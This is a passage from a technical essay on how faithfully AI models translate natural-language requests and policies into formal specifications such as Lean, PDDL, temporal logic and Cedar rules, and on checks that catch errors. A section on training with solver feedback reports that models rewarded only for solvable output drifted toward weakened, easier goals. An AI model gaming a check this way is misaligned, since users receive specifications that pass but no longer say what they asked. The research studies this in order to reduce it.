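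Words about time are also easy to mistranslate. For *nl2spec*, Cosler, Hahn and colleagues (2023) asked five experts for sentences that would be hard to translate into temporal logic. One was "a holds until b holds or always a holds", which the expert translated as (a U b) | G a, where U is "until", G is "always" and the bar is "or". The second half is necessary because a U b is false if b never happens. For example, a shop's rule "no refunds until a manager approves" might be translated as ¬refund U approved. If the manager never replies, that formula is false even though the agent has paid nothing. The formula also places no limit on refunds after the first approval.

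"When" can mean at once, at the next step (X) or eventually (F). For "when a customer returns an item, the agent pays a refund", these give three different formulas:

- G(return → refund)
- G(return → X refund)
- G(return → F refund)

A log of past actions can never show a violation of the last of these, because the refund might still come. Another expert wrote, "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps." The expert meant that b must hold now or one step later, but the model's formula required b exactly two steps later. The model also translated "whenever a holds, b holds as well" as G(a & b), which requires both a and b to hold all the time. With that formula, a shop that wanted a receipt with every refund would get a rule that requires a refund at every moment.

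### When readers differ without noticing

Most ambiguity does no harm, because everyone settles on the same reading. De Bruijn and Dekkers (2010), in *Ambiguity in Natural Language Software Requirements*, ran a Dutch grammar program on 102 requirements from a failed software project. It found an average of 33 possible grammatical structures for each requirement it could analyse, even with a limit of 50 per requirement. Three professionals who read the same requirements agreed on the meaning of 36 and gave two or three interpretations of each of the other 66.

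*Analysing Anaphoric Ambiguity in Natural Language Requirements* (Yang, de Roeck and colleagues, 2011) calls an ambiguity "nocuous" if different readers interpret it differently. Chantree and others had earlier distinguished such ambiguities from innocuous ones, which have only one reasonable reading in practice. On this view, whether an ambiguity is harmful depends on who will read the text as well as on the text itself.

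Ambiguity does the most damage when nobody notices it. Kamsties, Berry and Paech (2001) warn that customers and developers can disagree about a requirement without knowing it. Berry and colleagues call the cause unconscious disambiguation, in which a reader assumes that the first meaning that comes to mind is the only one. Because the reader isn't puzzled, they have no reason to ask what was meant.

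The handbook's best example is an instruction to shut off pumps if the water stays above 100 metres for more than four seconds. This could refer to the mean level over the four seconds, the median, the root mean square (a kind of average that gives more weight to high values) or the minimum. The engineers assumed the minimum without noticing the alternatives. But the tank had large, rapid waves, so the average level could be dangerously high while the troughs kept dipping below 100 metres, which would keep the pumps running. The handbook's writers admit that they too saw only one meaning, because nobody had told them about the waves.

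In still water, all four readings give the same result. Similarly, a limit on each refund and a limit on each order have the same effect in a shop that never pays more than one refund per order. The two limits differ when refunds are split, just as the four readings differ when there are waves, so someone who knows that split refunds happen should check the request.

Berry and colleagues also describe a simple test, asking ten people what a sentence means, but point out that an eleventh might still find another meaning. If one reader in ten finds an unusual meaning, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

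### Twelve readings of one sentence

The refund request leaves at least three questions open.

"Refunds over $100" is a plural, like the clerk's "both", so the $100 threshold could apply to each refund or to the total of several. If it applies to a total, the shop might add up the refunds on one order or all those a customer receives in one day.

A rule that refunds "over $100" need approval can leave it unclear whether a refund of exactly $100 does. Strictly, "over" excludes it, but people who set limits don't always choose the word carefully. The same ambiguity arises in the handbook, where a display format for "up to 12 aircraft" may or may not include 12.

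The request leaves open how much one approval covers, which is the "all" and "a" problem again. A manager's approval could cover one refund or every refund on the order.

The first question has three possible answers and the other two questions have two each, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 candidates. In the table, `paid(order)` is the amount already refunded on the order, and `paid_today(customer)` is the amount already refunded to the customer that day.

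| No approval needed if | Otherwise, a manager approves this refund | Otherwise, a manager approves the order |
|---|---|---|
| `amount ≤ 100` | 1 | 2 |
| `amount < 100` | 3 | 4 |
| `paid(order) + amount ≤ 100` | 5 | 6 |
| `paid(order) + amount < 100` | 7 | 8 |
| `paid_today(customer) + amount ≤ 100` | 9 | 10 |
| `paid_today(customer) + amount < 100` | 11 | 12 |

The machine wrote candidate 2. The owner meant whole orders, so only candidates 5 to 8 remain. The owner may never have thought about the other two questions. If nothing in the shop costs exactly $100, the boundary will rarely matter.

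There isn't always a strictest candidate to choose for safety. Two refunds on one order a week apart add up only if the shop counts by order, while two refunds on different orders on the same day add up only if it counts by customer, so neither way of counting is stricter in every case. A cautious translator could require approval whenever any of the twelve candidates would. That rule can't be too loose if the owner meant one of the twelve, but it would be too strict for most shops.

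Twelve is also an undercount, because the request leaves open whether the $100 includes delivery charges and whether managers may approve refunds to themselves. Each further yes-or-no question doubles the number of candidates, so ten such questions alone would give 1,024. An owner is unlikely to read 1,024 rules but can answer ten questions in a few minutes.

### Ambiguities and omissions

All this reading may not pay off, and de Bruijn and Dekkers provide the best evidence against it. Their project took over 40,000 hours instead of the planned 10,000, and ended in 2009 after an independent test team reported more than 100 blocking issues. The contractor blamed ambiguous requirements for many of them.

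The researchers examined 40 of the most serious issues, including the five that looked most likely to involve ambiguity. They blamed ambiguity only if the program satisfied one valid reading of the requirement, the testers had rejected it because of another, and clearer wording would have prevented the dispute. Only one issue met all three conditions, and it concerned a requirement that batch programs finish "within a reasonable time frame". The work on it took about 550 hours, or 2% of the overrun.

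The study covers one project, whose team knew from the start that the document was unclear. They held workshops with the customer and wrote an elaborate design to clarify it. De Bruijn and Dekkers suspect that ambiguity does more harm in a document that people trust, because nobody asks about it. A request that a model translates within seconds is much more like the trusted kind. The study is better evidence that talking to the customer works than that ambiguity is harmless.

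Omissions were a bigger problem. Five of the 40 issues had no corresponding requirement. The contractor had accepted another 27 as mistakes in the program, but when the researchers rechecked 13 of these, they found no requirement for nine. So at least 14 of the 40 issues concerned something the document never mentioned.

An ambiguity is easier to find than an omission because a careful reader can look at the ambiguous phrase and list its meanings. Berry and colleagues don't cover missing information in their handbook, but they borrow an example of it from Gause and Weinberg. The example is a request for a way to protect a small group of people from a hostile environment. An igloo, a Bavarian castle and a space station would all meet this request because it doesn't specify the cost, the size or the kind of environment.

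Comparing candidates doesn't reveal an omission they all share. For instance, none of the twelve refund rules covers store credit. To find such gaps, someone has to ask about the business rather than the wording of the request, such as what else customers ask for or what happens when every manager is on holiday. Some people would call the missing words "per order" an omission rather than an ambiguity, but the label matters little as long as someone asks about them.

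### Sampling and translating phrase by phrase

An easy way to look for ambiguity is to have a model translate the request several times and compare the results. If the translations differ in meaning, someone should look at the difference, because the request may be ambiguous or the model may have made a mistake.

Agreement between translations is much weaker evidence about whether a request is ambiguous than disagreement is. Suppose a model interprets "refunds over $100" as meaning single refunds 95% of the time. Three independent runs will all give that reading 86% of the time, and ten runs will 60% of the time. If the model always interprets it that way, more runs will never reveal the alternative. Different models may interpret it differently, but they were trained on much of the same text, so they may also favor the same reading.

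Cosler and colleagues combine sampling with a translation that the user can correct piece by piece. Their tool, nl2spec, prompts the model for a formula and a list that pairs each phrase of the request with its part of the formula. It does this several times (three in their tests) and displays the most common version, with the alternatives in a drop-down menu. The user can edit, add or delete pairs, and the model then translates the whole sentence again with the corrected pairs in its instructions. In the "next two steps" example, correcting the one phrase fixed the formula.

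The researchers tested this on the experts' 36 sentences, at least nine of which were ambiguous, and accepted only the meaning the expert intended. Codex, an OpenAI model now several generations old, got 16 right at first and 31 after at most three rounds of edits. The improvement depends on an editor who knows both the intended meaning and how to write it in temporal logic, which few shop owners could do.

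Seeing each phrase next to its translation might still help the owner. Reading "a manager's approval" next to `approved(order)` could lead the owner to ask why one approval covers the whole order. But "over $100" and `amount > 100` look like an exact match, so the owner would see no sign that the model could have added earlier refunds to the amount.

### Do models notice an open choice?

Most tests of translation allow only two verdicts, faithful or unfaithful. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a benchmark with a third, "not decidable". It applies when the source leaves a real choice open and reasonable readings would lead to different verdicts on the same formal statement. Reviewers must not use it just because they are unsure. Experts link each phrase of a mathematical text to its counterpart in Lean and give each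 link one of the three labels. The whole statement is unfaithful if any link is unfaithful, and otherwise not decidable if any link is not decidable.

By this standard, the shop's rule is "not decidable" rather than a faithful or unfaithful translation of the request, so the reviewer should ask the shop instead of studying the formula any longer.

Feng and colleagues then tested whether models notice such cases. They withheld the surrounding textbook material from 146 statements, which made 85 of them undecidable. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra recognised 28.2% of the 85, the older GPT-5.6 Sol 16.5%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 only 2.4%. The models missed the rest even though the instructions defined a label for undecidable statements and offered it as an answer.

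Lack of mathematical skill doesn't explain these results. When given context that fixed the meaning one way or the other, Astra judged both versions correctly in 96.9% of cases. For 52 of the 85 statements, it judged both versions correctly in all three attempts, yet without the context it gave a definite verdict every time. This looks very much like the unconscious disambiguation that Berry and colleagues describe in people.

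One of the missed cases is a theorem about isosceles triangles. Some mathematicians count equilateral triangles as isosceles, but Euclid did not. The Lean version includes them, and Astra labeled it faithful all three times. This mistake would do little harm, since a theorem about the wider class also holds for the narrower one. The same mistake in an access rule would be more serious, because each extra case the rule allows is another way for money to leave the shop.

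The benchmark uses mathematics and has the model act as a reviewer, so the rates for business rules may differ. It also measures whether models notice an open choice, not whether they would ask the user about it. But a model can't ask about a choice it hasn't noticed, and these rates are too low to rely on the model to ask.

### Asking, then rewriting the request

A clarifying question should offer the options in the user's own terms: "Does the $100 limit apply to each refund, to all refunds on an order, or to everything a customer gets back in a day?" Any answer removes eight of the twelve candidates, and the other two questions reduce the remaining four to one. An example can make the choice even easier. But users can lose patience with questions, so it makes sense to ask only when the answer would change a decision the shop will really face.

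The answer can also depend on who is asked. The support manager who typed the request may be thinking of single refunds, while the owner who pays for them may be thinking of whole orders. If they disagree, the shop has to settle its policy before anyone can translate the request.

The answers then belong in the request itself, where the next reader will find them. De Bruijn and Dekkers spent half a day rewriting five ambiguous requirements using the handbook's advice, and their review panel then agreed on the meaning of four of them. The average length rose from 25 words to 46, and the new versions left the developers less freedom than the customer had intended.

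The shop might write, "A manager must approve each refund that takes the total refunded on its order above $100." This is meant to express candidate 5, but it has a new gap. Once $120 has been refunded on an order, another $60 refund doesn't take the total above $100, because the total is already above it. Replacing "takes" with "leaves" covers that refund too. The sentence still doesn't mention store credit.

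## How often machine translations keep the meaning

Even a clear request can be mistranslated. Researchers have estimated the chance of this, t in the earlier formula, for several formal languages. The share of translations they judged faithful ranges from 11% to 100%. Much of this variation comes from differences in how each group set the task and what it counted as faithful.

### Three ways to score a translation

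No program can prove that a formula means the same as an English sentence, so researchers need a substitute. One option is for an expert to write a reference specification and for software to test whether the machine's version is equivalent to it. This test is exact, but it can give the wrong result if the reference is wrong. ProofNet, an older collection of mathematical statements with Lean translations, has known faults in 31% of its references, so *ShadowBench* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) left those problems out when it used the collection.

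Equivalence can also be hard to prove. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) paired 40 Lean statements that an expert had confirmed with other accepted translations of the same sentences. Their software proved 113 of the 183 pairs equivalent and reached no result on the other 70, some of which may be equivalent too. Any two true theorems imply each other, because each can be proved without using the other, so the software accepts a proof that one statement implies another only if the proof uses the first statement.

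Experts can compare a formula with a sentence directly, and most studies treat the majority verdict as correct. But experts disagree, and the majority is sometimes wrong. Zhang and colleagues describe a case in which most reviewers accepted a statement that left out the condition a ≤ b, and a check in Lean confirmed that the statement is false without it.

A judge model is cheap to run and needs no reference, but it can wrongly accept or reject a translation. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, used one to check planning problems, then reviewed 24 of the outputs by hand. The judge model agreed with them on 13, which is close to chance. It had accepted three unfaithful problems and rejected eight faithful ones. They chose the 24 to cover different kinds of output, so the agreement rate across all outputs may be higher or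 lower.

### Statements that compile but mean something else

Zhang and colleagues gave eight systems 227 statements from university textbooks on algebra, topology, and real and complex analysis to translate into Lean. They accepted a translation if it compiled, meaning that it is well-formed Lean code, and two judge models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness.

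They tested this rule on 59 translations by a ninth system, and its verdict matched the majority verdict of three reviewers on 54 of them. The rule accepted 46 translations, and the reviewers found 44 of those faithful. The judge models rejected seven others that compiled, and the reviewers found three of those faithful.

The most successful of the eight systems was an agent built on GPT-5.2. It could search Lean's mathematics library Mathlib, get a draft from a specialised model, and test its statement in Lean. Of its 227 translations, 198 compiled (87.2%), but the rule accepted only 131 (57.7%). Reviewers read all 67 that compiled but were rejected. They confirmed 54 as real errors and judged the other 13 faithful.

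One of the errors concerns a textbook theorem that a set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Mathlib defines the inverse of a matrix that has none as zero. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition in the Lean version without containing the identity, so the Lean theorem is false. The agent had translated each phrase into its obvious Lean counterpart, and a reader who didn't know Mathlib's convention would see nothing wrong.

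Most of the gap came from letting the agent try its statements in Lean. Without tools, GPT-5.2 wrote 54 statements that compiled, and the judge models accepted 45 of them. With Lean's error messages, it wrote 203 that compiled, and the judge models accepted 127. The number accepted nearly tripled, but the number that compiled and were rejected rose from 9 to 76. Error messages help a model repair a statement, but an easy repair is to drop or change whatever caused the error, which can change the meaning.

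The rule accepted long runs least often. It passed 82.9% of translations that took one or two steps and 11.5% of those that took 19 to 24, though some of this gap may arise because harder statements take more steps. AWS's policy writer also tries again when an automatic check fails, so a policy rule that needed several attempts is probably worth reading more closely than one that passed on the first.

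A statement that doesn't compile wastes time but does little other harm, because nobody can enforce it. The share of compiled statements that are unfaithful matters more, and Zhang and colleagues estimate it at 30% for this agent.

### When most rejections are the judge model's mistakes

In an October 2026 test, two much newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, translated the statements without tools. About 95% of their translations compiled. GPT-5.2, now the only judge model, accepted each model's translations for 83.3% of the statements, compared with 20.7% when GPT-5.2 had translated them itself.

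That left 54 translations that compiled but that GPT-5.2 rejected. Claude Opus 5.5 examined each one with access to Lean, and GPT-6.1 Sol checked its conclusions. They classified only four as translation errors. They attributed 32 rejections to mistakes by the judge model, 11 to faulty textbook statements, and the remaining seven to one or both of these causes.

The judge model need not have got any worse for this to happen. Let e be the share of compiled translations that are unfaithful, f the chance that the judge model rejects a faithful one, and m the chance that it accepts an unfaithful one. The share of rejections that are real errors is then

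e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f]

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with f and m both at 10%. For 1,000 compiled translations, it works out like this:

| Unfaithful translations | Unfaithful and rejected | Faithful but rejected | Rejections that are real errors | Errors among accepted translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 270 | 70 | 79% | 30 of 660 |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% | 10 of 820 |
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% | 1 of 892 |

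The same problem occurs in screening for a rare disease, where most positive results are false alarms because so few people have the disease. In the bottom row, the judge model still catches nine errors in ten, but someone has to read 108 rejected translations to find nine bad ones. That may be worth doing for a bank's refund rules, but the reader may get used to false alarms and start dismissing every rejection.

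The judge model made some clear mistakes. It gave two identical statements scores of 10 and 2 out of 10. It also objected that a product of two permutations was the inverse of the one the textbook meant, but a calculation in Lean showed that the product was right. Asking it again didn't help much. After five more attempts on each rejected translation, 37 of the 50 that weren't translation errors remained rejected, and a majority of the new verdicts accepted two of the four real errors. Requiring a second judge model to reject as well only raised the share of real errors among the rejected translations from 7% to 12%.

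Four of the textbook statements were false as printed. Opus added the missing condition to three of them, while Astra translated them literally. For these three, GPT-5.2 accepted Astra's versions and rejected the corrected ones, but it did the opposite for the fourth. Neither policy is obviously right, because a translator that corrects a request without saying so may give the user what they meant or change what they asked for, and only the user can tell which.

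The 83.3% therefore doesn't mean that 17% of the translations were wrong. If the review is right, up to 94% of Astra's 227 translations and 95% of Opus's compiled and had no translation error. The true figures may be lower, because nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. The review also misses about one in six of the errors that people find, and Opus reviewed some of its own work. The textbooks are public, so both models may have seen them in training.

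### Longer theorems and whole projects

Han and colleagues set a harder task, in which a system must write both the formal theorem and its proof for 178 problems from postgraduate and research mathematics. To score the result, experts and a language model split the intended theorem into simpler ones, called shadows, which together are equivalent to it. For instance, if the theorem has two conclusions, each can be a shadow. The system's theorem must imply every shadow, and the shadows together must imply the system's theorem.

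The best system was Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, running Opus 4.8 with extra tools for searching and compiling. It compiled 61.8% of the problems and passed 11.2%. Of the 110 theorems that compiled, 20 passed completely and 65 failed in both directions. Another 20 followed from the intended theorem but didn't imply all of it, and five implied the intended theorem but didn't follow from it. If a theorem states less than the user asked for, Lean will accept a proof that the user would not. Such a theorem is also easier to prove, which may partly explain why 20 of the theorems stated too little.

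On these longer theorems, judge models agreed with experts less often than a rule that rejects everything would have. Han and colleagues had three models vote three times each on theorems that had compiled, then compared the majority vote with the experts' verdicts. The majority vote accepted only 9.3% of the faithful theorems, and fewer than a quarter of the theorems it accepted were faithful. It agreed with the experts 78.5% of the time because most of the theorems were wrong and it rejected most of them. Rejecting every theorem would have produced 82.2% agreement.

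The shadow tests agreed with the experts in 98.8% of cases. They require a correct reference, so they are useful for evaluating a translator but can't check a new request that nobody has formalized yet.

ProofNet's statements are shorter and mostly have one conclusion. On these, the panel recognised 88.9% of the faithful translations by one small model. Across 16 models, the rates of compiling and passing differed by an average of only 2.1 percentage points. So the same kind of judge model can be fairly reliable on short statements and fail on long ones.

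In a large project, a reader may learn almost nothing from the main theorem alone. *MechAlign* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) examines 201 main results from Lean projects that OpenAI published for 173 mathematical manuscripts. One of these results is just the line `theorem main : MainStatement`, so its whole meaning is in definitions elsewhere. Its manuscript describes a two-dimensional shape built from triangles, but nothing in the Lean version limits the shape to two dimensions. OpenAI acknowledges the omission in its notes. GPT-6 Astra had access to the entire project but missed the omission and reported a match.

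Shen and colleagues wrote a program that follows a theorem's definitions and leaves out the proofs. For this theorem, it reduced 4,550 declarations to the 24 that determine the meaning. Reading 24 is much more reasonable, though they haven't yet measured whether it makes reviewers more accurate.

### Solving the wrong planning problem

Dantas and colleagues took their low figures for planning, about a quarter to a third correct, from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024). A program could parse 96.1% of the PDDL problems that GPT-4o wrote, and a planner could solve 94.4%, but only 24.8% matched the problem described in the text. The best model that Zuo and colleagues trained for the task reached 34.2%.

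The equivalence test turns each planning problem into a graph of objects and the facts that connect them. It adds any facts that the goal implies but doesn't list, then checks whether the objects can be matched so that the two graphs are identical. The models repeatedly added object types to planning domains that had none, apparently because similar examples online have them. Many of the failures, like this one, had little to do with understanding English.

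Newer models get nearly all of this test right. Rosa and colleagues tested models on about 60 of its problems. GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, wrote an equivalent problem 27% to 42% of the time, depending on whether the prompt included an example. GPT-5.5 did so 93% to 98% of the time, and Opus 4.7 got all 60 right, after up to two rounds of repair.

They also tried PDDL 2.1, which adds time and quantities. Their pipeline, including the judge model, accepted 93% to 100% of the two stronger models' translations, but only 7% to 25% matched the reference. The rest weren't necessarily wrong, because no equivalence test was available for these problems. Instead, a match required the same objects, facts, goal and quantity to optimise, with only the names allowed to differ. On the Planetarium problems, where they could apply both tests, all of Opus's translations in the run without an example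 were equivalent to the reference, but this stricter test passed only 77% of them.

The texts in these tests are unusually tidy, with sentences such as "b1 is clear" that each correspond to a single fact in PDDL. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) used more natural text in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*. Colleagues at their company wrote 90 goals for eight planning domains, four of which were inspired by video games. More than half of the goals came from people who had never used PDDL. Half of the 90 can't be expressed in the vocabulary supplied, so the LLM should refuse to translate them.

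Six models from 2025 were right 92% to 96% of the time. Each still wrote a formal goal for two to four of the 45 goals that cannot be expressed formally, an error rate of 4% to 9%. This rate is the relevant one for the bank that wants to ban wire transfers on weekends. These errors were much more common with an earlier prompt, before the researchers added a list of reasons why a goal might be inexpressible.

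Training can make such errors more common. In *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) use "semantic drift" to describe a planning problem that the planner solves but that isn't the one the user described. With ordinary prompting, a small open model produced solvable problems 34.8% of the time, and 22.1% of those had drifted. When training rewarded only the planner's success, the model produced solvable problems 39.8% of the time, but 35.7% of those had drifted. The share of outputs that were both solvable and faithful fell slightly, from 27.1% to 25.6%.

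The most common kind of drift after this training was a weakened goal, which is easier to reach. The paper's own method also trains the model to predict whether a specification will work and to repair it when it doesn't. This reduced drift to 6.4%, and 66.3% of tasks were both solvable and faithful.

### "Unless" and "eventually" in aerospace

Ma, Wen and colleagues collected 112 requirements from two real aerospace systems for *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025). GPT-4o translated 49 of them (44%) correctly into temporal logic. It picked out 98.5% of the basic facts, such as whether a navigation mode is active, but often connected them wrongly. In their tool, Req2LTL, a model breaks each sentence into a tree of facts, conditions and time words, and fixed rules turn the tree into a formula. The tool was right 88.4% of the time.

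Some of GPT-4o's errors are debatable. In one requirement, the output "will be set to" one of four computations when a navigation mode is valid. GPT-4o wrote G(valid → output), which requires the output immediately. The reference formula is G(valid → F output), which allows any delay. The requirement doesn't specify timing, so Feng and colleagues' label "not decidable" might fit better than "wrong".

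Another requirement states how to combine angles from two navigation modules "unless" the system switches to a single module or the GPS signal returns. The reference formula uses U ("until"), so it has the same flaw as the earlier formula for "no refunds until a manager approves". A flight that used both modules to the end without GPS would violate the formula, even if it calculated every angle correctly.

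GPT-4o also did badly on Planetarium in 2024, and newer models have since come close to a perfect score on it. GPT-4o's 44% on these requirements is therefore a poor guide to what current models can do.

### Access rules

For access rules, the best evidence comes from AutoCedar (July 2026), a system that translates English into Cedar policies. Its output matched the reference policy in 89.0% of 200 cases, compared with 66.0% when a model generated the policy directly. This reduced the number of mismatches from 68 to 22.

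This result is closest to the shop's problem but doesn't cover all of it. An expert who read only "Refunds over $100 need a manager's approval" might well write a reference that limits each payment. The shop's faulty rule would then match the reference and count as a success. Like all the figures in this section, the 89.0% concerns only t and leaves out mistakes in the request itself.

### Why the figures don't form a ranking

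| Task | System | How the study scored it | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook statements in Lean | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 | One judge model | 83% |
| Advanced theorems in Lean, with proofs | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | Equivalence to a reference | 11% |
| Planetarium problems in PDDL | Opus 4.7 | Equivalence to a reference | 100% |
| PDDL 2.1 problems | Opus 4.7 | Near-exact match to a reference | 22–25% |
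| Goals in PDDL, half of them inexpressible | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Reference goals, expert review and refusals | 96% |
| Aerospace requirements in temporal logic | Req2LTL | Semantic accuracy | 88% |
| Access rules in Cedar | AutoCedar | Match to a reference | 89% |

The planning models received a list of the predicates they could use, which removes many chances for error. In Lean, a model has to find the right definitions among thousands and know their conventions, such as when something called an inverse is not actually one. Because of this difference, the table does not show that planning is easier than mathematics.

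Longer theorems are also harder to translate faithfully, because they have more places for an error and a single error makes the whole theorem unfaithful. The advanced theorems are about 1.6 times as long as ProofNet's by line count, and their formalizations need 4.5 supporting declarations on average, while ProofNet's need none. The advanced formalizations must also include a proof, so some of the 89% that failed did so for reasons unrelated to meaning.

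The scoring rule can change a result by more than 20 points. On the same planning problems, Opus 4.7 scored 100% under one rule and 77% under another. Anyone applying these rates to a new system should check whether its requests are as long and formal as those in the test, and whether the model is given a similar vocabulary. If not, translating 50 of the organisation's own rules and having an expert read the translations would probably be more informative.

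### One hundred rules

Even when each rule is very likely to be faithful, a policy with many rules can still be likely to contain an error. If each rule has a 99% chance of being faithful and errors are independent, a policy of 100 rules has about a 63% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99^100). At AutoCedar's rate of 89%, a policy of 20 rules would have about a 90% chance.

To have a 95% chance of getting all 100 rules right, the translator must be right about 99.95% of the time, or wrong on roughly one rule in 2,000. None of the results above shows that level of accuracy. Opus 4.7 got all 60 planning problems right, but its true error rate could still be nearly 5%, at the usual 95% confidence. Demonstrating an error rate of one in 2,000 would take about 6,000 test cases without a mistake. The full Planetarium test set from Zuo and colleagues has nearly 16,000 problems, which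 would be enough, but Rosa and colleagues ran only about 60.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If a model misreads "over $100" in one rule, it will probably misread it in others. The chance that a policy contains any error is then lower than 63%, but a policy with one error is likely to have several. Either way, the expected number is one wrong rule per hundred.

In Cedar, a call goes through if at least one "permit" rule matches it and no "forbid" rule does. In a set of 100 rules, one "permit" rule that is too loose can therefore let an agent make a payment the user meant to block, even if the other 99 rules are translated faithfully.

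## Checks a machine can run without asking anyone

Before an expert reads a long machine-translated policy, software can remove some of the wrong rules by looking for faults that hardly any user would want, such as a condition that no action could meet.

### Five checks on a rule's structure

Five of these checks need only the rules and a description of the agent's tools. The table lists them roughly from least to most computation and shows each one applied to the shop's rule, which allows a refund if `amount ≤ 100 or approved(order)`.

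| Check | Example of a failure | The shop's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax and types are correct | `amount ≤ "blue"` | Passes: the refund tool takes an order and a numeric amount |
| Some action satisfies the rule | `amount ≤ 100 and amount > 200` | Passes: it allows a $50 refund |
| Some action violates the rule | `amount ≤ 100 or amount > 50` | Passes: it blocks a $120 refund without approval |
| No two rules contradict each other | One rule requires an order to be pending, another requires it to be delivered | Passes: it is the only rule |
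| The rule doesn't block the step that would satisfy it | No tool may run before a manager approves, including the tool that requests approval | Passes: it restricts only refunds |

So the rule that let the agent pay out $120 in two parts has nothing wrong with its structure.

A parser and a type checker perform the first check. For the next two, a program can use a solver, which either finds values that make a formula true or proves that there are none. If no values make the rule true, no action can satisfy it. If no values make the rule's negation true, every action satisfies it, so the rule restricts nothing. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), a system that translates requirements into temporal logic, uses the negation test and labels formulas that pass its two checks "verified output". That label is too strong, because a formula can pass both solver tests and still be wrong. In the nl2spec tests,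 a model translated "whenever a holds, b holds as well" as G(a & b), which requires both a and b to hold at all times. This formula would pass both solver tests because it is neither impossible nor always true.

Contradictions are harder to judge because rules often conflict on purpose. In Cedar, for example, a "forbid" rule that overrides a "permit" rule is a normal way to write an exception. A program can report that two rules overlap, but not whether the overlap is an intended exception or a mistake.

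### A rule that blocked authentication

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) counted how often machine-written rules have faults like these. Their system, NOMOS, compiles a company's written policy into rules for a gateway. They tested it on the airline and retail parts of τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations.

One clause required the agent to authenticate the user before any action. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated. But the agent could authenticate users only with two of the blocked tools, which look up a customer by email or by name and ZIP code, so no conversation could have got past its first step.

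NOMOS finds this fault with a table of the tools that can make each condition true. The program removes the tools listed for a rule's condition from the set that the rule blocks. For the authentication rule, this unblocks the two lookup tools and leaves the others blocked, as intended. If a condition depends on tools that the company doesn't have, nothing can satisfy it, so the program rejects the rule.

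| Fault | Airline candidates | Retail candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the tools that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| Requires the customer's confirmation just to read data | 5 | 0 |
| Depends on an input that the tool doesn't take | 8 | 1 |
| Has a condition that no available tool can satisfy | 5 | 0 |
| Applies to every tool, with no way to narrow it down | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 29 of 79 (36.7%) | 7 of 53 (13.2%) |

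The program repaired or rejected all of these. The percentages count some mistakes more than once because the model translated each policy five times. In an experiment that is easier to interpret, Yu and colleagues generated new candidates with every check turned off. Eight of the 14 airline rules and three of the five retail rules that NOMOS produced could not work. With the checks on, every rule could work.

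The translations came from a fairly small open model. A frontier model made fewer of these mistakes, but six of its 91 candidate rules for the airline system depended on an input the tool didn't take. Another of its rules required authentication, and because the airline system has no tool for that, the rule would have blocked every call.

These checks are easy to run partly because the model must choose each condition from a list a person wrote in advance. They don't establish that the chosen condition means the same as the clause. The check for self-blocking rules tests each rule separately, so two rules can still block each other's tools. Yu and colleagues wrote such a pair, and NOMOS loaded it without a warning. When two rules require contradictory order statuses for the same tool, NOMOS removes both rules from that tool. This resolves the contradiction but leaves the tool with neither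 restriction, so someone should read the list of repairs.

Most of the faults in the table would be obvious on the first day, because the agent couldn't do its job. A prohibition that depends on missing information is more dangerous. In NOMOS, a requirement blocks the call when the information is missing, but a prohibition lets the call through, and the fault may go unnoticed.

### Specifications that pass and are still wrong

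In *Expecto*, Lee and Heo (2026) measured how many errors remain after these checks in specifications for programming problems. Their tool translates a problem's description into a specification, in a language based on Dafny's. In one experiment, it checked only syntax, types, and whether the specification was contradictory or trivially true. The researchers then tested each specification on correct outputs and on wrong ones, which they made by shuffling the correct outputs.

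| Result | Basic problems | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 93 (57%) | 40 (31%) |
| Too strict: rejects a correct output | 42 | 54 |
| Too loose: accepts at least half of the wrong outputs | 24 | 25 |
| Both | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 164 | 127 |

The model was GPT-4.1 mini, so a current one would probably get more specifications right. Adding the tests for contradiction and triviality to the syntax and type checks helped only a little. The number of wrong specifications fell from 79 to 71 (about 10%) for the basic problems and from 92 to 87 (about 5%) for the competition problems. The scoring was also lenient, since a specification could accept nearly half of the wrong outputs and still count as right.

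### Replaying old conversations

Some rules have a sound structure but would stop an agent from doing ordinary work. To find them, Yu and colleagues replay recorded conversations in which an agent worked without a gateway. In the conversations where the agent completed its task, they count how many calls each new rule would have blocked.

In a trial on a telephone company's policy, one clause read "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request". The compiled rule forbade sending a payment request while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the company should send one. The rule passes every structural check, but in the replay it would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful conversations. The rule also applied to the tool that resumes a phone line, where it refused none of the 44 calls to that tool, so the right repair was to remove it from the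 payment-request tool and keep it on the other.

NOMOS flags a rule if it would refuse at least 90% of a tool's calls in successful conversations. No airline or retail rule reached that level, but one airline rule came close, refusing five of six bookings. That rule requires a separate confirmation from the customer for each change, while the recorded agent often made several changes after one "yes". A live agent could ask again after a refusal, but the replay can't show this because the recorded conversation continues as if the gateway had not refused the call. A high refusal rate is therefore a good reason to read a rule, but it doesn't prove the rule is wrong.

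Replay also needs recordings, which a new agent doesn't have. And because it counts refusals, it finds only rules that are too strict. Replaying the two $60 refunds would produce no refusals, since the shop's rule allows both.

### What a lower violation rate measures

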